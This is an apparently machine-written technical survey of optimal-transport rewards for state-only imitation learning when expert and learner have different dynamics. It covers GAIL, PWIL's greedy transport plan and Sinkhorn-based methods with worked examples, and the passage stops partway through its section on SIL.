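# Optimal-transport objectives for imitating from states alone when expert and learner have different dynamics

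## Imitating from states alone when the learner moves differently

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recordings of an expert instead of from a hand-written score of its performance. In state-only imitation, the recordings contain the expert's states, such as positions, joint angles and speeds, but not the commands that produced them. This is harder under dynamics mismatch, where the same command affects the expert and learner differently or the two have different commands altogether. One family of methods for this case uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible.

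*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case. A robot with a low speed limit has to get through a maze, and it can learn only from a recording of a much faster robot. The slow robot cannot execute the fast robot's commands. If it approximated them, for example by driving at full speed for three seconds and then turning left, it would turn too early and hit a wall. The recording is still useful because it shows which corridors lead out.

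The same problem arises in less artificial cases. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the example of a self-driving car whose gear transmission differs slightly from that of the car used to record the demonstrations. They add that expert actions would be of little use here even if they had been recorded, since the same action leads the two cars to different next states.

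How badly copied actions fail depends on how the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's, which the learner cannot infer from the recording. Liu and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, which fits the learner directly to the expert's recorded actions, on altered versions of the Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. It scored 4,937 on an Ant with a tenth of the normal density, but 551 on one with twice the normal density and a doubled gear setting.

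### Which occupancies a learner can reach

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a starting distribution p₀, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The rule P is the dynamics. A policy π(a | s) specifies how likely each action is in each state. Run a policy many times, note where it goes, and the result is its occupancy:

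ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the total equal one. Summing over actions leaves ρ(s), the discounted share of time spent in each state. Similarly, ρ(s, s′) is the distribution over pairs of consecutive states.

Not every distribution is the occupancy of some policy. Mass in a state has to come from somewhere, either from the start or from a previous state by way of the dynamics. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, present this as a conservation law:

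ρ(s) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(u, b) P(s | u, b)

where the sum runs over all previous states u and actions b. An occupancy is feasible for a learner if it satisfies this equation with the learner's own P. Within one environment the correspondence is exact. As Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, recall from earlier work, each feasible state-action occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing ρ(s, a) by ρ(s) recovers it. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) states the same result with the restriction up front: it holds in a single environment. Change P and the set of feasible occupancies changes with it. The expert's occupancy satisfies the equation for the expert's dynamics, and nothing guarantees that it does so for the learner's.

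A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, shows the problem. The expert moves two cells per step and stops at cell 4, while the learner can move only one. With γ = 0.9, the expert's occupancy is 0.10 on cell 0, 0.09 on cell 2 and 0.81 on cell 4. A learner that always moves toward cell 4 has occupancies of 0.100, 0.090, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.656 on the five cells in order. No policy can match the expert's occupancy, because the learner cannot reach cell 2 without spending a step in cell 1, where the expert has no mass, and can put at most 0.656 on cell 4.

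So an objective that demands an exact match has no solution here. What matters is how the objective prices the mismatch that remains.

### How a discriminator becomes a reward

Adversarial imitation uses a classifier to compute the reward. At each iteration, Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, runs the current policy and collects its state-action pairs. It trains a neural network, the discriminator, to tell these pairs from the expert's. It then turns the network's output into a reward and improves the policy on it by reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a later refinement, describes the policy as receiving a reward "for confusing the discriminator".

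For a fixed policy the best possible discriminator has a closed form. If D is the probability that a sample came from the expert, and ρₑ is the expert's occupancy, then

D = ρₑ / (ρₑ + ρ)

Ho and Ermon's cost function amounts to the reward −log(1 − D), which at this optimum equals log(1 + ρₑ/ρ). The reward at a point therefore depends only on the ratio of the two occupancies there. In the corridor, with the learner moving at top speed, a states-only version would give rewards of about 0.69, 0, 0.75, 0 and 0.80 in the five cells. The reward is zero in cells 1 and 3, although the learner has to cross both.

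Ho and Ermon also showed that the loop minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best discriminator's score equals this divergence up to a constant. In their 2016 experiments, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on simulated locomotion tasks, but the learner was given the expert's actions and had the same body.

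By this formula, when the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is one half everywhere and the reward is flat. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the final discriminator is not a valid reward function. This matters for training one robot on a reward learned with another.

The designer must also choose what the discriminator compares. State-action pairs are the most demanding choice, because the learner must take the expert's actions in the expert's states, and a recording of states does not contain those actions. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) replaced them with state transitions, pairs (s, s′) of one state and the next. They reasoned that an imitator should have the same effects on the world as the expert, whatever actions it takes.

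How much does this give away? Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, found an exact answer for the case of shared dynamics. Write KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard measure of difference, between the learner's distribution and the expert's. Then

KL over (s, a) = KL over (s, s′) + KL over the action, given (s, s′)

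The last term measures how much the expert and learner differ in which actions they use to produce a given transition. It cannot be negative, so matching state-action pairs implies matching transitions, but not the reverse. For example, in a robot hand with redundant joints, many combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. If only one action can produce each transition, the last term is zero and the two objectives are equal.

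This theorem no longer applies once the dynamics differ, and matching transitions is itself a strict requirement. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, describe a grid where the expert walks the main diagonal while the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. The learner can still visit every cell the expert visited by passing through neighbouring cells, but it cannot reproduce any of the expert's transitions. A discriminator with enough capacity would then separate the two sets of transitions perfectly, and its output would not help identify which of the learner's moves were better. The same problem occurs in the corridor, since a slow robot cannot go from cell 0 to cell 2 in one step.

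Liu and colleagues match only the state distribution ρ(s) because this constrains the learner least. But if the expert runs 100 laps of a cycle and the learner manages 10 slow laps in the same time, their state distributions roughly agree even though the learner has not learned to run. The problem is smaller if the state includes velocity, because fast and slow laps then occupy different states. Torabi and colleagues had already raised the same concern about cyclic tasks. Liu and colleagues address the problem by adding a second component that predicts the next state.

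Dropping the actions does not by itself make a discriminator work when the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's. Gangwani and Peng trained an Ant to walk under normal gravity and gave GAIL only the resulting states. GAIL did well when the learner also had normal gravity, but failed when the learner's gravity was halved.

### Moving mass from learner to expert

Optimal transport prices the mismatch by distance. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, use the traditional picture of earth-moving. Suppose the learner visits T states x₁, …, x_T and the recording holds N expert states y₁, …, y_N. Each learner state is a pile of dirt of mass 1/T, and each expert state is a hole with room for 1/N. The ground cost d(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the price of moving one unit of dirt from pile i to hole j. A transport plan is a table θ in which the entry θᵢⱼ records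 how much dirt makes that trip. The entries cannot be negative, and they obey two constraints:

- each row sums to 1/T, so that every pile moves completely;
- each column sums to 1/N, so that every hole fills exactly.

The cheapest plan defines the distance between the two sets of states:

W = min over θ of Σᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) θᵢⱼ

This is the primal form. When the ground cost is a true distance, W is the Wasserstein distance.

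Take two learner states at 0 and 3 metres along a line and two expert states at 1 and 5 metres, with distance in metres as the ground cost. Each state carries mass ½. The cheapest plan is:

| | Expert at 1 m | Expert at 5 m | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at 0 m | ½ (cost 1) | 0 (cost 5) | ½ |
| Learner at 3 m | 0 (cost 2) | ½ (cost 2) | ½ |
| Column sum | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Its total cost is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. The crossed plan, which sends 0 to 5 and 3 to 1, has a total cost of 3.5.

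There is a second route to the same number. Instead of searching over plans, search over functions f that assign a height to every state and whose slope never exceeds one, meaning that f changes by at most one unit per unit of ground cost:

W = max over f of (average of f over expert states − average of f over learner states)

This is the dual form. In the example, f(x) = x gives an expert average of 3 and a learner average of 1.5, so the difference is again 1.5. In practice, a neural network called the critic approximates the best f.

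In the corridor, with distance in cells as the ground cost, a learner that never leaves cell 0 is 3.42 from the expert, one that walks to cell 2 and stops is 1.71 away, and one that always moves at full speed is 0.32 away. The distance never reaches zero because the learner cannot reproduce the expert's occupancy, but it still ranks the three learners sensibly. This ranking depends on the ground cost, which Zhu and colleagues insist is a modelling choice and not a numerical detail. In a real maze, for example, two points on opposite sides of a wall would count as neighbours under straight-line distance.

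The two forms give the same distance but can give different rewards for each state. Under the primal plan, a natural reward is minus the cost of moving that state's mass: −0.5 for the learner state at 0 metres and −1.0 for the one at 3 metres. Liu and colleagues instead take a state's critic value, subtract the critic's average over the expert states, and divide the result by the number of learner states. With f(x) = x, that yields −1.5 and 0. Both pairs add up to −1.5, but they rank the two states in opposite order. The optimal critic is also not unique. A function with heights 0, 1, −1 and 1 at the positions 0, 1, 3 and 5 respects the slope limit and attains 1.5 too, but its rewards are −0.5 and −1.0, the same as the plan's. Because reinforcement learning uses only the rewards, two methods that minimise the same distance can still train quite differently.

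### Two minimisations, or a minimum against a maximum

The learner wants a policy with a small W, so each form now acquires an outer minimisation:

- Primal: min over π, min over θ, of the total cost of the plan.
- Dual: min over π, max over f, of the gap between expert and learner averages.

In the primal form, the policy and the transport plan minimize the same objective. Dadashi and colleagues base their method on this form, and *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) applies it to transitions without expert actions. In the dual form, the critic maximizes the objective while the policy minimizes it, as in GAIL but with a different measure of the discrepancy between expert and learner. Xiao and colleagues train this way, using the critic as the reward.

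The difference matters most when the inner problem is solved only approximately, as it usually is. Any valid plan has a transport cost of at least W, so a poor plan overestimates the distance, and if the policy drives that estimate close to zero, the true distance must also be close to zero. Any valid critic gives at most W, so a poor critic underestimates the distance. For example, a constant f satisfies the slope limit but gives a distance of zero for every policy. A policy can therefore do well against a weak critic while remaining far from the expert. Chang and colleagues argue that adversarial critics are hard to tune in practice and, citing evidence from 2021, that they estimate the Wasserstein distance poorly.

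The primal form also has drawbacks. The optimal plan depends on all the states of an episode, so the exact reward can be computed only after the episode ends. Alternating between optimising the plan and the policy can also stall short of the joint optimum. If a method computes a plan but learns its ground cost by maximising the distance, training is adversarial again, because the policy is trained to minimise that same distance.

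### The question in dispute

Advocates of optimal transport claim that its rewards are smoother than a discriminator's and transfer better to a learner with different dynamics. Xiao and colleagues derive the smoothness from the slope limit on the critic, and expect smooth rewards to be easier for reinforcement learning to optimise. The argument for better transfer is that a state near the expert's path still earns some reward even when the learner cannot reach the path itself.

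The early experiments are a weak test of the second claim. In 2020, Dadashi and colleagues gave the learner and expert the same simulated bodies and, in their locomotion tasks, used the expert's actions. Chang and colleagues removed the actions in 2023 but kept the bodies the same in their benchmarks. Liu and colleagues in 2019, and Gangwani and Peng in 2020, changed the physics, but both combined a Wasserstein critic with other components, so a good result does not show which component produced it.

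Researchers also disagree about how to design a transport method. Dadashi and colleagues and Chang and colleagues compute the reward directly from the demonstrations. Sinkhorn imitation learning computes its transport plans with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate solver, and researchers dispute whether the ground cost should be learned. Liu and colleagues argue that a Wasserstein term needs to be paired with a next-state predictor. Others design the ground cost to reflect how easily one state can be reached from another, or focus on keeping matches in temporal order. When the learner's states share no coordinates with the expert's, Gromov-Wasserstein matching can be used because it compares distances within each space and needs no distance between the two.

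## The case for computing the reward directly from demonstrations

The simplest transport method, Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), trains only the policy. Dadashi and colleagues compute its reward from the recorded demonstrations and a fixed ground cost, without a discriminator or a critic. They object to adversarial methods mostly on practical grounds. The policy and the discriminator train against each other, so the reward keeps changing. The user also has to choose the discriminator's architecture, optimiser, regularisation and learning-rate schedule, and run more trials after each bad choice, whereas PWIL's reward has only two hyperparameters.

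Dadashi and Hussenot (2020) add a second argument in *Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime*, a post on Google's research blog. Researchers usually score an imitator by the true reward of the task, which a simulator supplies but which is missing in the situations that call for imitation. The Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations does not require this reward, so researchers can use it to measure success on a real robot, with any imitation method.

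PWIL is also of interest when the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's, although Dadashi and colleagues do not emphasize this. It does not train a discriminator to tell expert from learner, so it avoids the failure that occurs when a discriminator separates the two perfectly.

### Filling the expert's states one at a time

Reinforcement learning works best with a reward after every step, but the optimal transport plan depends on the whole episode. PWIL instead uses a greedy plan, which is easier to compute and matches each learner state to expert states before the next learner state arrives.

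Suppose an episode has T steps and the recording holds N expert state-action pairs. At the start of the episode, each expert pair has room for a mass of 1/N. After every step of the learner, the algorithm does the following:

1. It gives the learner's new state-action pair a mass of 1/T and sets the cost of this step to zero.
2. It finds the nearest expert pair that still has room.
3. It moves as much of the mass there as fits, and adds that mass times the distance to the cost.
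4. If the expert pair is now full, it deletes that pair for the rest of the episode. If the learner's pair has mass left over, it returns to step 2.
5. Once all the mass has moved, it converts the cost into a reward.

When T equals N, this matches each learner step to the nearest remaining expert pair, then removes that pair from the list. With two learner steps and four expert pairs, each step is matched to two pairs. With more steps than expert pairs, several steps share a pair. The list resets at the start of the next episode.

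By the end of an episode every pile has moved and every hole is full, because the piles and the holes both add up to one. The greedy table therefore meets both constraints on a transport plan and, like any valid plan, costs at least W:

W ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ, where cᵢ = Σⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) θᵢⱼ under the greedy plan θ

The inequality puts no limit on how far the greedy total can sit above W.

A small example without actions shows where the gap comes from. The expert's states are 0, 2 and 5 on a line, and the learner visits 0, then 3, then 2.

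| Learner state, in order | Greedy match | Distance | Best match | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | | 2 |

Each state carries a mass of ⅓, so the greedy cost is 4/3 and the true distance is 2/3. The greedy plan goes wrong at the learner's second state, 3, which it matches to the expert's 2 because 2 is closer than 5 and the learner's next state is not yet known. When the learner then reaches 2, only the expert's 5 is still unmatched, so this state has the highest cost of the three even though it coincides exactly with an expert state. If the learner had visited 0, 2 and 3 in that order, its state 2 would have had zero cost and the greedy total would have equalled the optimal one.

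PWIL's reward for a state depends on what the learner did earlier in the episode, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the tradeoff for avoiding adversarial training. A discriminator's reward for a given state drifts from one training iteration to the next. PWIL applies the same rule throughout training, but the reward for a given state changes within an episode as the learner's earlier states use up the expert states available for matching. The learning algorithm receives only the current state and action, so the same pair can come with different rewards that nothing in its input explains. This counts against calling the reward smooth.

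Researchers disagree somewhat about how large the gap is in practice. Dadashi and colleagues computed the exact distance at the end of evaluation episodes and called their bound "empirically tight". In 2023, Chang and colleagues compared the greedy plan with a Sinkhorn plan and found that the Sinkhorn plan gave a tighter bound, which they considered crucial for consistent performance.

### From cost to reward

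The reward for step i is

rᵢ = α exp(−β T cᵢ / √(|S| + |A|))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of coordinates in the state and the action. The factor T cancels the mass of 1/T, and the square root compensates for the fact that distances grow with the number of coordinates. The remaining two numbers are α, which sets the largest possible reward, and β, which sets how fast the reward falls with distance. Dadashi and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 for each and used 5 for both on all their locomotion tasks. Their ground cost there is the Euclidean distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations.

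With these settings, the reward falls steeply as the mismatch grows. A learner's pair that misses its expert match by 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate receives 3.03 out of a possible 5. A miss of 0.5 standard deviations receives 0.41, and a miss of 1 receives 0.03, beyond which the reward is nearly flat.

The exponential also means that maximising the reward is close to, but not the same as, minimising the bound. Two steps with distances of 0 and 2 have the same transport cost as two steps with distances of 1 and 1, but they earn much more because one exact match is worth more than two near misses. In the example above, with α and β at 5 and the same scaling, the order 0, 3, 2 earns 5.44 in total and the order 0, 2, 3 earns 10.04, although both episodes visit the same states.

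### Six bodies in a simulator

Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL in 2020 on six tasks in the MuJoCo simulator: a reaching arm (Reacher) and five walking or running bodies (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). They trained an expert on each task's true reward, then recorded 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations. They kept one transition in every 20, except on Reacher, whose episodes last only 50 steps. This thinning makes the task hard for behavioural cloning. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, it leaves PWIL 50 expert pairs, each with enough weight to match 20 learner steps.

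The researchers compared the method with Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), a refinement of GAIL that reuses old experience and so needs fewer interactions with the environment. Both methods trained for a million steps, or 2.5 million on Humanoid, and every run was repeated with 10 random seeds.

| Task | Better final score | Faster learner |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PWIL | similar |
| Walker2d | similar | similar |
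| HalfCheetah | PWIL | DAC |
| Ant | PWIL | DAC |
| Reacher | DAC | DAC |
| Humanoid | PWIL | DAC stayed poor throughout |

Dadashi and colleagues concede that DAC's speed seems to contradict the claim that adversarial methods waste interactions. They reply that the interaction count leaves out the trial runs needed to tune the discriminator. They also note that some stripped-down variants of PWIL learned faster than DAC on HalfCheetah and Ant.

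PWIL's headline result was on Humanoid, where it consistently scored above 7,000 on average from a single subsampled demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues describe it as the first method to do so. Other researchers had treated Humanoid as solved at 5,000, a score the simulated body can get by standing, whereas at 7,000 it runs.

DAC's failure on the same task is the main evidence that adversarial methods are brittle. The DAC paper reported no results on Humanoid, and its published settings did poorly there, so Dadashi and colleagues searched 729 combinations of learning rates, exploration noise and other settings. Only seven led to an average score above 1,000. The search was thorough, but it covered only one implementation on one task. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) covers far more, with over 500,000 trained agents on ten tasks and more than 50 adjustable settings.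 On the easier tasks, which were often the only ones used in earlier work, discriminators could perform excellently without explicit regularisation. Standard regularisers such as dropout often worked about as well as those designed for adversarial training. The large number of settings supports the complaint about tuning, but the results on easier tasks suggest that discriminators are less fragile than the Humanoid results imply.

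PWIL's reward has only two hyperparameters, but the reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimizes it has many more. Dadashi and colleagues searched over that algorithm's learning rates, exploration noise and update frequency. When they tried two other algorithms, both reached roughly expert level on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher, but on Walker2d some seeds did well and others badly. One of the two also needed different amounts of expert data in its memory for different tasks.

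The comparison with DAC does not isolate the effect of the reward either, because the two methods used different, though related, learning algorithms. PWIL also began with 50,000 expert state-action pairs in its memory of past experience, all labelled with the maximum reward. Without these pairs, PWIL scored lower, significantly so on Walker2d and Ant. Part of its lead on Ant may therefore come from the stored expert actions.

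The second measure of success was the Wasserstein distance to the demonstrations. PWIL ended closer to the expert than DAC on four tasks, about level on HalfCheetah and further away on Reacher. Dadashi and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, since PWIL optimises that distance and DAC does not. Comparing methods by this distance therefore favours the one trained on it. The distance also fell as DAC learned, a more useful finding because it supports using the distance to monitor a method with a different objective when no task score is available.

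### What happens when parts are missing

Dadashi and colleagues then removed or changed one part of PWIL at a time, keeping the other settings fixed. The variant closest to state-only imitation drops the actions from the ground cost. They claim only that it "recovers non-trivial behaviors on all environments". This variant also has to start with an empty memory, because there are no expert actions to store, so either change could explain its drop in performance. In 2023, Chang and colleagues reported scores for state-only PWIL that ranged from near the expert's on Hopper to almost nothing on HalfCheetah.

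A second variant, which uses the plain Euclidean distance without dividing by standard deviations, performed significantly worse on every task except Hopper. Rescaling the coordinates matters because it changes which states count as close. If a body's joint speeds vary far more than its joint angles, the unscaled distance mostly compares speeds. PWIL avoids tuning a discriminator, but it still requires choosing a good distance.

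The third variant gives every expert pair unlimited capacity, so each learner state goes to its nearest expert state. Performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A learner in this variant can earn the full reward by staying near a single expert state for the whole episode. Limited capacity prevents this because the state soon fills up, which pushes the learner to cover everything the expert did. Tracking the remaining capacity also makes the reward depend on history.

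### Opening a door from images

The locomotion tests used a hand-designed distance between vectors of joint angles and speeds. There is no such distance for images, since two pictures of nearly the same scene can differ in most of their pixels. Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on images with a simulated hand that has to open a door whose position changes in every episode. People recorded 25 demonstrations in virtual reality. PWIL received only the rendered frames, 84 by 84 pixels, and no actions.

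The researchers computed the distance with a network they had trained beforehand on the demonstrations alone. They trained it with temporal cycle-consistency, which aligns frames from different videos of the same task so that frames showing the same stage get similar codes. Each code is a list of 32 numbers, and the ground cost is the Euclidean distance between two codes. The researchers trained on 20 demonstrations and held back five. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement about the order of frames, the chosen network scored 0.98 on the training demonstrations and 0.91 on the held-out ones.

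They also removed a possible source of easy reward. PWIL's reward is always positive, so where a fall ends the episode, the learner earns more just by staying upright. In the door task, the episode ends as soon as the door opens. To keep the learner from delaying this, the method treats the final state as if it lasted for the rest of the episode. This puts a large mass of the expert's distribution at that state, and a learner that never opens the door is penalized for the distance its own mass must move to get there.

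With β lowered to 1 and a different learning algorithm, PWIL consistently opened the door within 1.5 million steps across 10 seeds. This is the experiment nearest to imitation from states alone, and it shows that the method can work with a learned distance and no actions. However, the experiment did not compare PWIL with another method, and the demonstrators and the learner controlled the same simulated hand.

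*XIRL* (2021) applied the same kind of frame alignment across different bodies. It learned the codes from videos of several agents doing one task in different ways, and the resulting reward also worked for bodies absent from the training videos. This is encouraging for using learned distances when the expert and learner have different dynamics, but XIRL does not use PWIL's transport plan, so its success is not evidence for that plan.

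### What shared dynamics leave unshown

In all of these experiments, the expert and learner had the same body and physics. Dadashi and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that methods that infer a reward can generalise to environments with different dynamics, but they did not test whether PWIL does. Most of their results also depend on the expert's actions, which a state-only learner does not have.

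In a six-step episode in the five-cell corridor, the fast expert visits cells 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The learner can move only one cell per step, so its best path is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The greedy plan matches the learner's visit to cell 1 with the expert's only visit to cell 2, at a distance of 1. When the learner reaches cell 2, that expert visit is already taken, so the plan matches the learner with cell 4, at a distance of 2. The learner therefore gets a larger penalty in cell 2, which the expert visited, than in cell 1, which the expert skipped.

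The totals still rank learners correctly. Before dividing by six, the total cost is 4 for moving at full speed, 9 for stopping at cell 2, and 18 for never moving. But the learner is trained on the exponential of each step's cost, and with α and β at 5 the total rewards are 15.4, 5.2 and 5.0, so stopping at cell 2 earns barely more than never moving. With β at 1, as in the door test, the rewards become 21.5, 13.0 and 7.8, which are a much better guide. The higher β did well when the learner could match the expert almost exactly, but a learner that can't may need a lower one, and it is hard to tell which β to use without a task reward.

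Most later uses of PWIL also keep the dynamics the same for expert and learner. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2022), in *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*, gave it one demonstration of a simulated car driving through a maze at constant speed. PWIL had not solved the maze after a million steps, while their own method needed at most 100,000. They attribute the difference mainly to episode length, since PWIL trains on full episodes and their method on short pieces of the route. Their method also had the advantage of restarting the car at chosen points along the demonstration, which PWIL does not do. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) reports consistent improvements over baselines that include PWIL on robot manipulation tasks, again without a change of dynamics. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023)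 uses experts with altered bodies, but to test a different primal method.

Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) are the exception. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, they trained Hopper policies with PWIL in the normal simulator and then ran them, without retraining, in a disturbed one. Motor noise altered each action before the body carried it out, and transition noise altered the next state. They also tested GAIL policies under the same disturbances. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations, and the expert scored 3,570.

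| Disturbance on Hopper | PWIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,552 ± 200 | 3,506 ± 337 |
| Motor noise 0.1 | 2,189 ± 1,236 | 2,572 ± 1,008 |
| Motor noise 1.0 | 218 ± 86 | 252 ± 128 |
| Transition noise 0.001 | 3,011 ± 958 | 3,209 ± 756 |
| Transition noise 0.002 | 1,961 ± 1,144 | 2,672 ± 1,012 |
| Transition noise 0.005 | 807 ± 500 | 1,377 ± 901 |
| Transition noise 0.01 | 469 ± 319 | 616 ± 563 |

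The PWIL policies did slightly better than the GAIL policies without noise but worse in every disturbed condition. This is only weak evidence that PWIL is more fragile, because the spreads are wide and the test covers one body. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that a transport reward produces a robust policy.

Qi and colleagues also reused PWIL's reward for planning. Before each move, their planner sampled several actions from the policy, simulated each one under the undisturbed physics, and picked the one with the highest predicted return. This raised the score from 2,189 to 2,637 at a motor noise of 0.1, and from 807 to 942 at a transition noise of 0.005. It made almost no difference at the highest transition noise. The gains suggest that the reward contained some guidance that the policy had not learned.

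Even so, this experiment doesn't test whether a learner with different dynamics can learn useful behavior from a reward computed from the expert's states. The policies were trained under the expert's dynamics and met the changed ones only afterwards, with no chance to adapt, whereas a learner with its own body trains in that body from the start. Testing this would mean training with PWIL's state-only reward under altered physics, as Gangwani and Peng did with GAIL when they halved the gravity. Neither Dadashi and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues ran such a test.

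## Sinkhorn rewards and the dispute over learned costs

PWIL's greedy plan fixes each match before the learner's episode ends. A method can instead solve the whole matching problem afterward. Exact solvers become slow on long episodes, so imitation methods usually solve a smoothed version with the Sinkhorn algorithm.

The papers introducing two such methods disagree about whether the ground cost should be learned. Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, introduced Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL) and concluded that a neural network has to learn the cost by adversarial training. Chang and colleagues, who introduced Observational Off-Policy Sinkhorn (OOPS), found that a learned cost did harm and that a fixed distance worked better. Both groups base their conclusions on ablations, experiments that change only one part of a method.

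### Smoothing a transport plan

The smoothed problem adds a second term to the transport cost:

W_ε = min over θ of [ Σᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) θᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ log(T N θᵢⱼ) ]

The constraints on rows and columns stay the same. The second sum is zero when every learner state spreads its mass evenly over all expert states, and it grows as the plan becomes more selective. The number ε sets how strongly the method favours an even spread. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best plan by rescaling a table:

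1. Fill each entry with exp(−d(xᵢ, yⱼ)/ε), so that cheap trips get large numbers and expensive trips get numbers near zero.
2. Multiply each row by whatever constant makes it sum to 1/T.
3. Multiply each column by whatever constant makes it sum to 1/N. This disturbs the rows, so return to step 2.
4. Stop when the rows and columns are both close enough to their targets.

Take the earlier example, with learner states at 0 and 3 metres, expert states at 1 and 5 metres, and ε = 1.

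| Stage | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| After scaling rows | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After scaling columns | 0.331 | 0.017 | 0.169 | 0.483 |
| After many rounds | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.440 |

The exact plan puts ½ in the first and last columns and zero in the others. The smoothed plan puts 12% of the mass on the crossed trips, which raises the transport cost from 1.5 to 1.74.

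Once the plan is finished, each time step receives the cost of moving its own mass as a penalty:

rₜ = −Σⱼ d(xₜ, yⱼ) θₜⱼ

Here the rewards are −0.74 for the state at 0 metres and −1.00 for the state at 3 metres, compared with −0.50 and −1.00 under the exact plan. An episode's rewards sum to the negative of its transport cost, so a policy that earns more reward visits states closer to the expert's.

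Smoothing also settles ties between optimal plans, such as the one in the corridor example. Over six steps, the fast expert visits cells 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, while the slow learner visits 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. One optimal plan matches the learner's cell 1 to the expert's cell 2 and the learner's cell 2 to the expert's cell 4. The other matches the learner's cell 1 to the expert's cell 4 and the learner's cell 2 to the expert's cell 2. Both have a total distance of 4, and an exact solver may return either. With a small ε, the Sinkhorn algorithm splits the mass equally between them, so the learner's average distance is 2 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2. PWIL's greedy plan gave 1 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2.

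### A perfect copy with a cost above zero

Smoothing brings an error of its own, entropic bias. Suppose the learner and the expert each visit the same two states, A and B, with a cost of 1 between them. The learner is a perfect copy, so the exact distance is zero. With ε = 1 the Sinkhorn table starts with 1 on the diagonal and exp(−1) = 0.37 off it, and a single scaling of the rows gives the final plan:

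| | Expert at A | Expert at B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner at A | 0.366 (cost 0) | 0.134 (cost 1) |
| Learner at B | 0.134 (cost 1) | 0.366 (cost 0) |

The transport cost is about 0.27, although nothing needs to move. With ε = 0.1, the off-diagonal entries are almost zero and the cost drops to 0.00005.

This error can change which learner looks best. If A and B are at 0 and 1 metres and the ground cost is squared distance, the table above is unchanged. A learner that stands at the midpoint for the whole episode has a ground cost of 0.25 to both expert states, so its transport cost is 0.25 under any plan. With ε = 1, this learner scores better than one that copies the expert perfectly.

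The debiased Sinkhorn divergence removes this artefact by subtracting what each distribution costs against itself:

S_ε(learner, expert) = W_ε(learner, expert) − ½ W_ε(learner, learner) − ½ W_ε(expert, expert)

With the smoothing term included, W_ε is 0.38 both between the perfect copy and the expert and between the expert and itself, so the copy's divergence is zero. The midpoint learner's divergence is 0.25 − 0 − 0.19 = 0.06, so the copy again scores better. Zhu and colleagues warn that without the correction, the objective keeps pushing the learner even after it matches the expert, but they note that many methods omit it. SIL and OOPS are among these methods.

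The omission does little harm if ε is small relative to typical costs. In the example with metres, switching to centimetres would multiply every cost by 100, and the same ε = 1 would hardly smooth at all. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise scaling ε to the costs. The algorithm converges slowly and has numerical problems if ε is too small, while the plan no longer depends on the distances if ε is too large. OOPS uses ε = 0.05. When Chang and colleagues raised it to 0.5, scores fell by 11% to 59% depending on the task.

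### SIL: a network that learns the cost

SIL computes a Sinkhorn plan between the learner's and the expert's state-action pairs. The plan depends on the whole trajectory, so the same pair can earn very different rewards in different episodes. Papagiannis and Li expected this to make the policy hard to train.

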